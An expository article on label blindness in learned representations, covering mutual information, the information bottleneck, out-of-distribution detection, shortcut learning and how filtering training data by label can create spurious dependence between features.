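# Label Blindness and Shortcut Learning When Training Data Are Filtered by Label

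## What does it mean for a representation to be blind to a label?

A learned representation is the internal description that a machine learning system computes from an input. It is blind to a label when it contains no information about that label. For example, a neural network trained to tell people apart from photographs of their faces might compute a list of numbers for each photograph, with nearly the same list for any two photographs of the same person. If the list is the same whether the person smiles or frowns, someone who has only the lists can do no better than guess when sorting the photographs by expression.

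Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, named the problem and proved a theorem about when it must arise. As an example, they took a network trained on unlabelled pictures of faces and mapped which regions of a picture most affected its representation. They found no strong effect around the eyebrows and mouth, where most of an expression shows. They were concerned about safety, because a system for driving or medical diagnosis should notice when it meets something absent from its training data, and it cannot do so from a representation that lacks the relevant feature. Medical images collected today contain no disease that first appears next year, and developers often choose which labels to keep, which raises the question of whether the selection of data can cause or cure blindness.

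The encoder is the part of the network that turns an input x into a list of numbers, called the representation, z. The training task, y1, is what the encoder learns to predict. The target label, y2, is the property that somebody wants to recover from z, and it may differ from y1. In the idealised version of the face example, each photograph consists of two independent parts: x1, which determines who the person is, and x2, which determines the expression. The training task depends only on x1, and the target label depends only on x2.

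Real faces do not separate identity from expression so cleanly. In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify 1,503 people, froze it, and fitted a simple output layer to classify seven expressions from its last block of layers. On camera angles excluded from the fitting, the layer was right 44.37% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing and 20.40% for a similar layer working from raw pixels. The identity network was therefore not blind to expression, although a network trained on pictures of land use, with no faces, still gave 33.0%, so a good part of what the layer used came from general-purpose visual features. The clean separation is an assumption, and conclusions based on it depend on how closely it holds.

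The network in the illustration by Yang, Yu and Desell learned through self-supervised training, in which the answers to the training task come from the data themselves, so nobody has to label anything. In contrastive learning methods such as SimCLR, a program makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. The encoder learns to give the two copies similar representations and to give copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. In rotation prediction, the program turns each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network learns to predict the angle. Researchers usually use these tasks to train an encoder for other purposes. The encoder may learn to represent facial expression if that helps to match the copies, but neither task requires this, and knowing whether a face is smiling helps little in predicting the rotation.

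Even when the training task is to predict the target label, as it often is, a classifier may be blind to the signal, the feature that defines the label, because it may have another way to get the label right. A nuisance is a feature that does not define the label but may be correlated with it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a case in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays. The signal is the state of the lungs, and the token is a nuisance. The token was also a shortcut, because it predicted the label in the training data but would stop doing so at another hospital.

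### Measuring information in bits

To say precisely how much a representation contains about a label, researchers use two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable a measures how uncertain its value is:

H(a) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(a|b) is the uncertainty about a that remains, on average, once b is known. Mutual information is the difference:

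I(a;b) = H(a) − H(a|b)

It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when a and b are independent.

In the smallest useful example, the input is two bits, x = (x1, x2), each an independent fair coin toss. For instance, x1 could be which of two people is in a photograph, and x2 whether that person smiles. Without seeing the encoder's output z, the uncertainty about the smile is H(x2) = 1 bit. If z = x1, seeing z leaves that uncertainty unchanged, so H(x2|z) = 1 and I(x2;z) = 1 − 1 = 0. If z = x2, or if z copies the whole input, z determines whether the person smiles, so H(x2|z) = 0 and I(x2;z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

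| Representation | Size H(z) | About the person, I(x1;z) | About the smile, I(x2;z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = x1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| z = x2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| z = (x1, x2) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Suppose the training task is to name the person. Both z = x1 and z = (x1, x2) allow perfect performance, but only z = x1 is blind to the smile, so high accuracy on the training task does not show whether an encoder is blind. That depends on whether training removes x2, the bit that the task does not need. The label blindness theorem concerns encoders that discard as much of this unneeded information as possible.

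Yang, Yu and Desell call the case I(y2;z) = 0 strict label blindness, and the case where I(y2;z) is close to zero approximate label blindness. They give no threshold for "close". As an example, suppose a representation's only information about the smile is a binary feature that matches x2 60% of the time. That feature carries about 0.03 bits of information about x2, and the best possible guess is right in 60% of cases instead of 50%. Under strict blindness, even a larger network on top of the representation gains nothing, because no computation on z can raise its mutual information with the label (the data processing inequality).

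### Absent, ignored or unreadable

When a system gets the expression wrong, there are three possible explanations, so the error alone does not show that its representation, z, lacks the expression. The information may be absent from z. It may be in z, but the output layer, the last step that turns z into an answer, gives it too little weight. Or it may be in z in a form that a simple reader cannot extract.

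Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network's outputs can be a poor guide to what its representation contains. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and trained a network on a version in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, called worst-group accuracy, was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The representation already contained the features of the bird, but the output layer had given more weight to the background. The network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which may account for some of what it contained about birds. But the group found the same pattern without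 pretraining on some of their artificial images, where a new output layer could read the signal from a network whose own worst-group accuracy was 0%.

Something similar happens in vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that these models fail to judge the slant of a textured surface, although a linear readout from the vision part of one model recovered the optical slant almost perfectly (R² = 0.988, where 1 is a perfect fit). *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models matched images of familiar, nameable things much better than images of things they had no name for, including faces, even where the representation retained the information the task required.

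Information that is present but hard to extract calls for a different measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal them, yet they are worthless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of permitted readers, say all linear classifiers, and ask how much the best reader in V improves its predictions by seeing z:

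I_V(z → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y|z)

Here H_V is the lowest average prediction loss that any reader in V can reach, without z in the first term and with z in the second. The difference between the terms equals ordinary mutual information if V includes every possible reader, but it can be far lower if V is small. A computation on z, such as decryption, can then raise it.

The two coins show the gap. Let z = (x1, c), where c is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Together x1 and c determine x2, so I(x2;z) = 1 bit, but neither alone gives any information about x2. A logistic regression can only add weighted evidence from each number, so it does best by predicting a probability of one half for all four inputs. Its usable information is therefore zero, even though a model that can compare x1 with c predicts x2 correctly every time.

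This matters when researchers inspect a representation, which they usually do with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen representation to predict some property. A probe that beats chance on fresh data shows that the information is there. A failed probe is less conclusive, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers read a low score as a sign either that the property is not present or that it is not usable. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network relies on what the probe found, because some of it may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Whether information is missing or just unused affects how to fix the problem. A new output layer takes little compute to train and can repair a shortcut like the one in Waterbirds, but information that never reached z can be recovered only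 through a different encoder or a second source.

### Detecting inputs with a new label

Many experiments on label blindness use a detection task, in which a system trains on data with a certain set of labels and then has to flag inputs whose label is outside that set. Researchers call inputs with labels in the set in-distribution (ID) and the others out-of-distribution (OOD). Only a new label makes an input OOD in this task, though the term could suggest any change in the data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where known classes look different. Under the convention in *COOkeD* (2025), a known class in unfamiliar lighting still counts as ID, because the classifier should handle it.

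A detector scores how unusual each input is and uses a threshold to decide which inputs to flag. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed what became the standard baseline, which takes the probability a classifier assigns to its most likely class and treats a low value as a sign that the input may be unusual. Without labels there is no such classifier, so the score is often a distance instead, such as how far an input's representation lies from those of the training inputs.

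How hard OOD detection is depends on the OOD inputs in the test. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on satellite pictures of residential and industrial areas. A picture of a forest or a river from the same collection is adjacent OOD, also called in-domain OOD. Its class is new, but its sensor, scale and style match the training pictures. A handwritten digit is out-of-domain OOD. It differs from a satellite picture in almost everything, so a detector can flag it without any information about land use. Adjacent inputs differ far less from the training pictures, which makes them the better test for label blindness. To build such a test, Yang, Yu and Desell set aside a random quarter of a dataset's classes, train on the rest, and repeat with other random splits. In their face data, the same person may then appear on both sides of the split with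 different expressions.

Two metrics summarise how well a detector does. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 100%, and a random score gets 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and a random score gets 95% because it accepts the same share of OOD inputs as of ID inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that other studies set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. A random score gets 95% under that convention too.

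AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors very differently. If every OOD input scores higher than exactly 90% of the ID inputs, AUROC is 90%, but FPR95 is 100% because every OOD input falls below the threshold. If 60% of the OOD inputs instead score above every ID input and the other 40% score below every ID input, AUROC falls to 60% but FPR95 improves to 40%.

Poor scores on either measure don't show why the detector failed. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may do badly even when the representation contains plenty of the relevant information, because the detector uses that information inefficiently. Held-out classes also aren't always hard to detect. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel held out topics from three text collections, and their baseline reached an AUROC of 75% on newsgroup posts, and 92% and 95% on two sets of Reuters news stories. Their experiment is an earlier example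 of the adjacent test, which Yang, Yu and Desell present as new to the field.

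## When does learning one task remove all information about another?

Suppose an encoder trained to name people keeps all the information it needs for that task and nothing else. If smiling doesn't help with that task, the encoder's representation contains no information about smiling. This is the label blindness theorem in outline. The proof takes only a few lines, so most of the doubt about it concerns the theorem's premises.

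### Keeping what the task needs and nothing else

A representation z is sufficient for the training task y1 if, for someone who already has z, the input x gives no further help in predicting y1:

I(x;y1|z) = 0

The left side is a conditional mutual information, the information that x and y1 still share once z is known. Equivalently, I(z;y1) = I(x;y1), so z predicts y1 as well as the whole input does. A full copy of the input is always sufficient. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(x;z), the number of bits it contains about the input.

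Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, split those bits into two parts:

I(x;z) = I(z;y1) + I(x;z|y1)

They call I(z;y1) predictive information and I(x;z|y1) superfluous information, which is the information z contains about the input x beyond the task's answer y1.

The information bottleneck, an idea from 1999, turns the search for a small but predictive representation into a loss to minimise:

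L = I(x;z) − β I(z;y1)

In L, one bit of predictive information offsets β bits of size. (Some papers put the weight on the size term instead, so a large β in those papers means strong compression.) Substituting the split gives L = (1 − β) I(z;y1) + I(x;z|y1). Suppose the input fully determines the answer. If β is above 1, the best encoder captures all of the predictive information and no superfluous information. If β is below 1, the best encoder gives the same output for every input.

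In the two-coin example, x1 is the person and x2 is the smile, so y1 = x1 when the task is to name the person. XOR is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match.

| Representation | Size I(x;z) | Predictive I(z;y1) | Superfluous | About the smile I(x2;z) | Loss at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z = x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| z = x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
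| z = x1 XOR x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z = (x1, x2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The representation with the lowest loss is z = x1, which here is the person's name. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that whenever each input has a single right answer, a copy of that answer alone is an optimal bottleneck representation. They regard such solutions as trivial and doubt that this kind of optimality is enough to make a representation useful.

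### The theorem and a short proof

Theorem 3.1 of Yang, Yu and Desell has four premises:

- The input consists of two independent parts, x1 and x2, so I(x1;x2) = 0.
- The part x1 determines the answer to the training task, so H(y1|x1) = 0.
- The representation z is sufficient for y1.
- No other sufficient representation has a lower bottleneck loss. All sufficient representations have the same I(z;y1), so this amounts to z being minimal.

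Therefore, I(x2;z) = 0. If a target label y2 depends only on x2, then I(y2;z) = 0 also, which is strict label blindness.

To prove it, note that the input determines the answer, so a sufficient z has I(z;y1) = H(y1). The split above becomes

I(x;z) = H(y1) + I(x;z|y1)

The representation z = y1 is sufficient and contains nothing superfluous. The smallest possible size is therefore H(y1), and every minimal z must have I(x;z|y1) = 0. For the smile this gives

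I(x2;z) ≤ I(x2;z,y1) = I(x2;y1) + I(x2;z|y1) = 0

The inequality holds because someone who sees both z and y1 knows at least as much as someone who sees only z. The term I(x2;y1) is zero because y1 depends only on x1, which is independent of x2. The term I(x2;z|y1) is zero because x2 is part of x, and z contains no information about x beyond what y1 contains.

The argument also works if x1 doesn't fully determine the answer, for example because annotators sometimes write a wrong name at random. We then replace y1 in the proof with the probabilities of each name given the photograph. Those probabilities still depend only on x1, and any sufficient representation determines them.

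Yang, Yu and Desell's own proof is longer and has a gap. They assume that the encoder adds no randomness, then consider separately a z that depends on x1 alone, on x2 alone, or on both. A z that depends on x2 alone cannot identify the person. They assume that a z that depends on both must contain information about x2, but the XOR row of the table is a counterexample. That z depends on both bits, yet someone who sees it still has only a 50% chance of guessing whether the person is smiling.

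The XOR alone doesn't help name the person, but the step also fails for sufficient representations. Suppose x1 includes a second fair bit, such as whether the person wears glasses, and let z be the pair (name, glasses XOR smile). This z is sufficient and depends on the smile, but has zero mutual information with it.

The theorem still holds because dependence on x2 adds to the information z carries about x, whether or not z reveals x2. For a deterministic encoder, I(x;z) = H(z) = I(x1;z) + H(z|x1). Sufficiency requires I(x1;z) to be at least H(y1), and H(z|x1) is positive whenever z depends on x2. I(x;z) is then greater than H(y1), so z is not minimal. In the glasses example, I(x;z) is 2 bits, but 1 bit would be enough. *Domain Feature Collapse*, the follow-up by Yang, Kar and colleagues, uses the same three-case proof for classifiers trained on a single domain, and that proof can be repaired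 in the same way.

### When the premises hold only roughly

Real features are seldom exactly independent, and no trained encoder is exactly minimal. The steps of the short proof give a bound for any sufficient z when the input determines the answer:

I(x2;z) ≤ I(x2;y1) + [I(x;z) − H(y1)]

A representation can contain information about the smile from two sources, what the answer reveals about the smile and the bits that z contains beyond the minimum. Achille and Soatto (2017) had already proved this bound in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* for variables independent of the task, where I(x2;y1) is zero. Theorem 3.1 is the special case in which z also has no excess bits. Achille and Soatto also showed that, when the input determines the answer, some variable independent of the task accounts for the whole excess. That variable need not be the smile, so a representation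 with many more bits than the minimum may still contain no information about the smile.

For the other source, suppose one of the two people smiles in 75% of photographs and the other in 25%. The name and a minimal representation z now each contain about 0.19 bits of information about the smile. Someone who has only z can guess the smile correctly 75% of the time, but can't tell either person's smiling photographs from their frowning ones.

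How much use are a few tenths of a bit? Yang, Yu and Desell answer with Fano's inequality, a standard result from the early 1950s:

H_b(e) + e log₂(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(y2) − I(y2;z)

Here e is the error rate of any method that predicts y2 from z, |Y| is the number of possible labels, and H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). For two equally likely labels, the inequality reduces to H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(y2;z). The error rate must be at least about 44% with 0.01 bits of information, 32% with 0.1 bits, and 11% with 0.5 bits. So even 0.1 bits can allow about 68% accuracy. With seven equally common expressions, 0.1 bits can raise accuracy from 14% to at most about 29%, so approximate blindness resembles strict blindness only when I(y2;z) is very small.

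Fano's inequality shows that if a representation contains little information about a label, predictions of the label from it will have a high error rate, so a low error rate implies a minimum amount of information. For instance, Schwartz and colleagues got 44.37% accuracy on seven expressions from their identity network. If the expressions were equally common, the network's representation contained at least about 0.38 bits about them.

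A high error rate, by contrast, puts no upper limit on the information. Yang, Kar and colleagues nevertheless write in their main text that poor detection implies low information. In their appendix, they write more carefully that it implies only a low lower bound on the information.

### Does compression always lose some label?

Theorem 3.1 identifies the lost information in advance but requires strong premises. Federici and colleagues had proved a more general result, called No Free Generalization. If a representation z′ has less information about x than another representation z does, there is some label y that z helps to predict and about which z′ has no information. In particular, if x is discrete and z′ discards anything, some label is predictable from x but not from z′. The result doesn't require independent parts or a particular training task, but it doesn't identify the label. Federici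 and colleagues construct one from the information z′ discards, by finding a variable y that is independent of z′ and determines x when combined with z′.

Yang, Yu and Desell use this result to argue that no single method of detecting new labels without labelled data can work for every set of labels. However, they consider only labels that can be computed from the input alone, and the construction may need outside randomness. Suppose a picture shows a cat, a dog or a bird with equal probability, and z′ records only whether it is a cat. Every label computed from the picture alone is at least partly predictable from z′. For example, if the label is "dog or not", a picture known to show a cat must be labelled "not dog". To get a label that z′ gives no information about, one can assign 0 to dogs and 1 to birds, and toss a coin for each cat.

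The difficulty is small in rich data, where many different images share each value of z′. Splitting each such group of images into two parts of nearly equal probability gives a label that depends only on the image and is nearly independent of z′. But this label may not be one that anybody would want to predict. Showing that an encoder is blind to smiles or diseases requires assumptions about smiles or diseases, like those of Theorem 3.1.

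### Do self-supervised tasks meet the premises?

Rotation prediction meets the independence premise almost perfectly. A program picks the angle at random, so the angle is independent of everything in the upright picture. As long as the angle is recognisable, x1 is the angle and x2 is the whole upright picture. Four equally likely angles amount to 2 bits, so a minimal sufficient representation contains 2 bits. It contains no information about the smile, who the person is, or whether the picture shows a face. Such an encoder would be useless for any other task, so researchers who reuse rotation encoders rely on them to retain more than the minimum.

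Ordinary training does not explicitly push a representation to be minimal. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, corresponds to a bottleneck loss with no penalty on how much information the representation keeps about the input. Under that loss, a representation that copies the whole input is as good as one that copies only the label. Any compression has to come from something else, such as noise during training or a narrow layer, and experiments are needed to show whether it happens in real networks.

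Contrastive learning is a worse fit. In SimCLR, the encoder has to predict one altered copy of a photograph, v2, from another, v1. Both copies show the same smile unless an alteration hides it, so the task depends on the smile as well as on the person. Federici and colleagues proved that if neither copy has information about a label that the other lacks, any representation of v1 that is sufficient for v2 keeps all the information about that label. An ideal contrastive encoder should therefore retain information about a smile that is visible in every copy.

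Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, consider that condition too idealistic. Their example pairs a video with its soundtrack, which share enough to identify who is present but not enough to track an object. For a later task T, they derive what the minimal sufficient representation z1 loses:

I(v1;T) = I(z1;T) + I(v1;T|v2)

The lost amount, I(v1;T|v2), is the information about T that is in v1 but not in v2. They recommend adding a term to the training loss that increases the information z1 keeps about the input, such as one that trains the network to reconstruct the picture. They report that this improved the performance of SimCLR and two similar methods on later tasks.

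The equation assumes that an encoder can keep exactly the information that the copies share, which isn't always possible. Suppose v1 shows both the person and the smile, while v2 always shows the person but has the mouth cropped out half the time. By the equation, z1 loses half a bit about the smile. But a sufficient z1 has to predict v2 as well as v1 does, including when the mouth is in the frame, so it needs all the information about the smile. The ideal encoder drops the smile only if the crop always removes it.

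Yang, Yu and Desell argue that the details of the copies don't matter, because a network trained without labels discards whatever is irrelevant to its own objective. That is true of a minimal representation, but in SimCLR the smile may be relevant to the objective. If their SimCLR network did ignore the mouth and eyebrows, Theorem 3.1 is probably not the reason. More likely, the network was not sufficient, because SimCLR's loss only trains the encoder to pick out the matching copy from a batch of pictures, and the person's identity, the background and the lighting may be enough for that.

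### Independence in a finite training set

The theorem refers to one probability distribution throughout, but a network trains on a finite sample. Features that are independent in the population can be tightly linked in the sample.

Independence, sufficiency and minimality guarantee blindness only when they all hold for the same distribution. Suppose the training set has one photograph of each of four people. Two have dark hair and two have fair hair, and one person in each pair is smiling. An encoder that outputs hair colour and smile distinguishes all four people using 2 bits. Identifying one of four equally common people requires 2 bits, so the encoder is both sufficient and minimal on the training set. On new photographs, in which each person smiles half the time, its representation contains one bit about the smile, and it confuses people whenever their expression changes. The encoder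 is therefore not blind to the smile, even though smile and identity are independent in the population and the encoder is minimal in the sample.

The link between x1 and x2 can be as strong as possible in the training sample. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that in most real training sets each input occurs only once, so the input determines the recorded label there even if labelling is noisy. Likewise, the ICML Facial Expressions dataset, which Yang, Yu and Desell used, has 28,709 training faces, and if x1 includes enough detail to differ in every photograph, it determines the expression within the training set. I(x1;x2) then equals H(x2), its largest possible value. A lookup table from faces to expressions would label all of those photographs correctly but would be useless for any others.

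More data can solve this for some tasks. If the task is to name one of two people, and the sample has 100 photographs with smiles distributed at random, the name carries on average only about 0.007 bits of information about the smile within the sample. More photographs of each person bring this closer to zero, and the encoder that relied on hair and smile starts making mistakes in training. More data doesn't solve the problem for contrastive learning, which treats every photograph as its own class. A larger collection has more classes, and each class still determines the expression in its photograph.

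Networks can learn links between inputs and labels that exist only in the training sample. Achille and Soatto trained a small image classifier on photographs with random labels, and it reached high training accuracy even though the pictures and labels were unrelated in the population. The information its weights needed grew in proportion to the number of photographs. With the real labels, the information needed to fit the data without overfitting levelled off. They proposed limiting the information in the weights, for example by adding noise to them, and proved under simplifying assumptions that this also limits how much information the representation of a new input can contain. Such a limit makes the network less likely to memorise individual photographs, and so brings training closer to the population-level problem that the theorem describes.

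## What does filtering the training data by label change?

Training data can also differ from the population because somebody selected them. Developers drop classes they don't need, remove harmful or low-quality material, or collect only what matches a search. A filter changes the distribution the sample comes from, so more data collected through the same filter will show the same links.

A filter causes blindness only if an ideal encoder trained on all the data has to keep information about the target label, while an ideal encoder trained for the same task on the filtered data doesn't have to.

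The two fair bits are enough to show how filters differ. Let x1 be 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben, and let x2 be 1 if the person in the photograph is smiling. A filter keeps each photograph with some probability w(x1,x2), and the photographs it keeps have the distribution

p′(x1,x2) = p(x1) p(x2) w(x1,x2) / P(kept)

| Photographs kept | Ann, no smile | Ann, smile | Ben, no smile | Ben, smile | I(x1;x2) in bits |
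|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| every smile, a third of the rest | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0 |
| all except Ann not smiling | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.25 |
| smiles only | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| unsmiling Ann, smiling Ben, 5% of the rest | 47.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 47.6% | 0.72 |

The two parts stay independent exactly when w is the product of a function of x1 alone and a function of x2 alone.

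### Filtering on the target label alone

If the filter ignores who is in the photograph, w depends only on x2, and

p′(x1,x2) = p(x1) · [p(x2) w(x2) / P(kept)] = p(x1) p′(x2)

So x1 and x2 are still independent. In the second row of the table, smiling photographs have risen from half of the data to three quarters, but Ann still appears in half of them and in half of the others. Yang, Yu and Desell state this in Lemma 3.2 as the result that no restriction of x2 to fewer values can reduce the uncertainty about x1.

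They combine the lemma with Theorem 3.1 to get Corollary 3.3. With x1, x2, y1 and y2 as in the theorem, choose any subset of the values of y2 and keep only the inputs whose label is in it. If z is sufficient for y1 on those inputs and minimises the bottleneck loss there, then I(x2;z) = 0 and I(y2;z) = 0. (Within the filtered data this follows directly, but extending it to the excluded labels takes a further assumption about how the encoder treats inputs it never met.)

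An ideal identity encoder trained on happy, sad and neutral faces is therefore as blind to those expressions as one trained on all seven expressions. The blindness comes from the training task, which doesn't require information about expressions, rather than from the filter, so choosing other labels can't remove it. Yang, Yu and Desell use this to justify their adjacent test, reasoning that a method blind to the label should score poorly on average over many random choices of held-out classes.

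However, the lemma applies only when the two parts are exactly independent. Suppose each person has a neutral face in half of their photographs. In the other half, Ann smiles 75% of the time and Ben 25%, and they frown in the rest. The name then carries about 0.09 bits of information about the expression. If a developer drops the neutral photographs, the name carries about 0.19 bits. When the two parts are only roughly independent, the choice of labels can make an ideal encoder somewhat more or less blind.

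### Filtering on both parts at once

Now drop only the photographs of Ann not smiling. Each of the other three combinations makes up a third of the data, so Ben appears in two thirds of the photographs and H(x1) is about 0.918 bits. Among the smiling photographs, which are also two thirds of the data, Ann and Ben are equally common. Among the others there is only Ben. Therefore

I(x1;x2) = H(x1) − H(x1|x2) ≈ 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.25 bits

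Ann and Ben smile equally often in the population, but in this training set a face without a smile is always Ben's.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study Data* gives the example of ear infections and throat infections that are independent in the population. Among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, someone without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because something else brought them to the clinic. The paradox is also called collider bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that in a causal diagram, arrows from the two causes collide in the variable that both affect, which here is attendance at the clinic.

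*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues that the same thing happens in large health studies when people's characteristics affect whether they take part. Researchers often accept that such studies give inaccurate estimates of how common a disease is but assume that the associations they find are sound. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) shows that fixing a variable can make two others dependent even when it is related to them only by logic, not by cause.

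How much dependence a filter creates follows from a rule in Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*. They use the odds ratio, which here is Ben's odds of smiling divided by Ann's. It equals 1 when the person and the smile are independent. For two bits, selection multiplies the odds ratio by

w(0,0) w(1,1) / [w(0,1) w(1,0)]

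Some filters that use both parts are harmless by this rule. Suppose one reviewer discards half of Ann's photographs at random, and another, working separately, discards half of the photographs without smiles at random. An unsmiling photograph of Ann survives with probability 1/4, a smiling photograph of Ann or an unsmiling one of Ben survives with probability 1/2, and a smiling photograph of Ben always survives. The multiplier is (1/4 × 1) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 1, so the parts stay independent. Dropping only the unsmiling photographs of Ann makes the multiplier 0, so the parts become dependent. Lemma 3.2 doesn't apply to either filter, because each depends on both x1 and x2.

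If every photograph clearly shows who the person is, the name is still a minimal sufficient representation despite the dependence. The name carries 0.25 bits of information about the smile in the training data, but none in the population, where both people smile equally often.

The result is different when some photographs don't reveal who the person is. If half of all the photographs are cropped to show only the mouth, an ideal encoder trained without the filter has three outputs, Ann, Ben and unknown, none of which carries information about the smile. With the filter, a cropped face that isn't smiling must be Ben's, while a cropped smile could belong to either person. A sufficient encoder has to distinguish these cases, so its output must depend on the smile in cropped photographs. If it still identifies people correctly whenever their faces are visible, its output carries about 0.34 bits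 about the smile in the unfiltered population. The filter has put information about the label into the representation by making the smile useful for the training task. The encoder will also attribute every unsmiling mouth to Ben, which will be wrong half the time outside the training set.

A developer may create this situation while trying to filter on the label alone, because most filters use an estimate of the label. Suppose an automatic filter is meant to remove all photographs without smiles, but removes all of Ann's and only half of Ben's. Every unsmiling face left in the data is then Ben's, and I(x1;x2) is about 0.17 bits. Filters for language-model training data have similar faults. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifiers used to select high-quality text are prone to learning spurious features such as context length, in which case they select partly by length.

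### Leaving only one value

Suppose the training task is to name both the person and the expression. On the full set of photographs, the answer has 2 bits of entropy, and every sufficient representation must contain the expression. If a filter keeps only smiling photographs, the expression part of the answer is always the same, so a representation of the person alone, z = x1, is sufficient and minimal. Here the filter does cause the loss of the expression, which the same task required on the full set. Corollary 3.3 doesn't cover this case because Yang, Yu and Desell exclude variables with zero entropy.

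Such training neither rewards nor penalises an encoder for keeping the smile. When everyone smiles, the encoders z = x1, z = (x1,x2) and z = x1 AND x2 (which is 1 only for a smiling Ben) all split the photographs into the same two groups, so all three are sufficient and minimal on the training data. In the population, they contain 0, 1 and about 0.31 bits about the smile, respectively. The training data can't determine which encoder a network learns, so the result depends on the network's initial weights and the training method.

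A filter can make a feature constant even when several label values remain. Suppose surprise is the only one of seven expressions with raised eyebrows, and a developer removes it from the training data. A classifier can learn to distinguish the other six without representing eyebrow height, which a detector would need to recognise surprise as new. Data from one hospital or one camera can make many features constant at once, the problem that *Domain Feature Collapse* addresses.

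Something similar can happen in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing language model further on a small, selected dataset. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes datasets whose creators chose both a task and a persona, such as a misaligned or politically right-leaning one, and used that persona in every example of the task. Because the persona never varies, the examples don't distinguish learning the task from adopting the persona.

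### Tying a nuisance to the label

Suppose instead that a classifier has to predict the smile. The smile is now the signal s, and the person is a nuisance n. A filter keeps every photograph in which s = n, meaning Ann without a smile or Ben with one, and a fraction q of the others. Matching photographs make up half of the population, and the filter keeps all of them. The other half contributes only q/2, so the matching share of the training data is

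(1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1/(1 + q)

| q | Share with s = n | I(s;n) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 95.2% | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |

At q = 0.05, a classifier that only recognises people is right on 95% of the training photographs and 50% of photographs in the population. The person isn't a sufficient representation, because the smile is needed for the remaining 5%. An ideal encoder would keep the smile for any q above zero, although the benefit shrinks quickly as q falls. At q = 0.05, the smile adds 0.28 bits to the 0.72 bits that the person already provides. A finite sample can also contain no mismatches, which happens about 37% of the time with q = 0.001 and 1,000 training photographs.

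At q = 0, the signal and the nuisance are the same bit in the training data. A representation z = n is sufficient and minimal there, yet I(s;z) = 0 in the unfiltered population. The filter causes this, because on unfiltered data a representation of the person alone would predict the smile no better than chance. But z = s and z = (s,n) would fit the training data equally well, so the filter allows a network to discard the signal but doesn't force it to. For instance, the Waterbirds network of Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features of the bird despite training on such data. Networks still often rely on the nuisance, partly because of the data and partly because of how they are trained.

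*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a filter with q = 0 that keeps positive restaurant reviews that mention the ambiance and negative ones that don't. This leaves 4,038 training examples, with 4,279 counterexamples used as the test set. A model trained on the filtered reviews learns to predict a positive opinion when a review mentions the ambiance.

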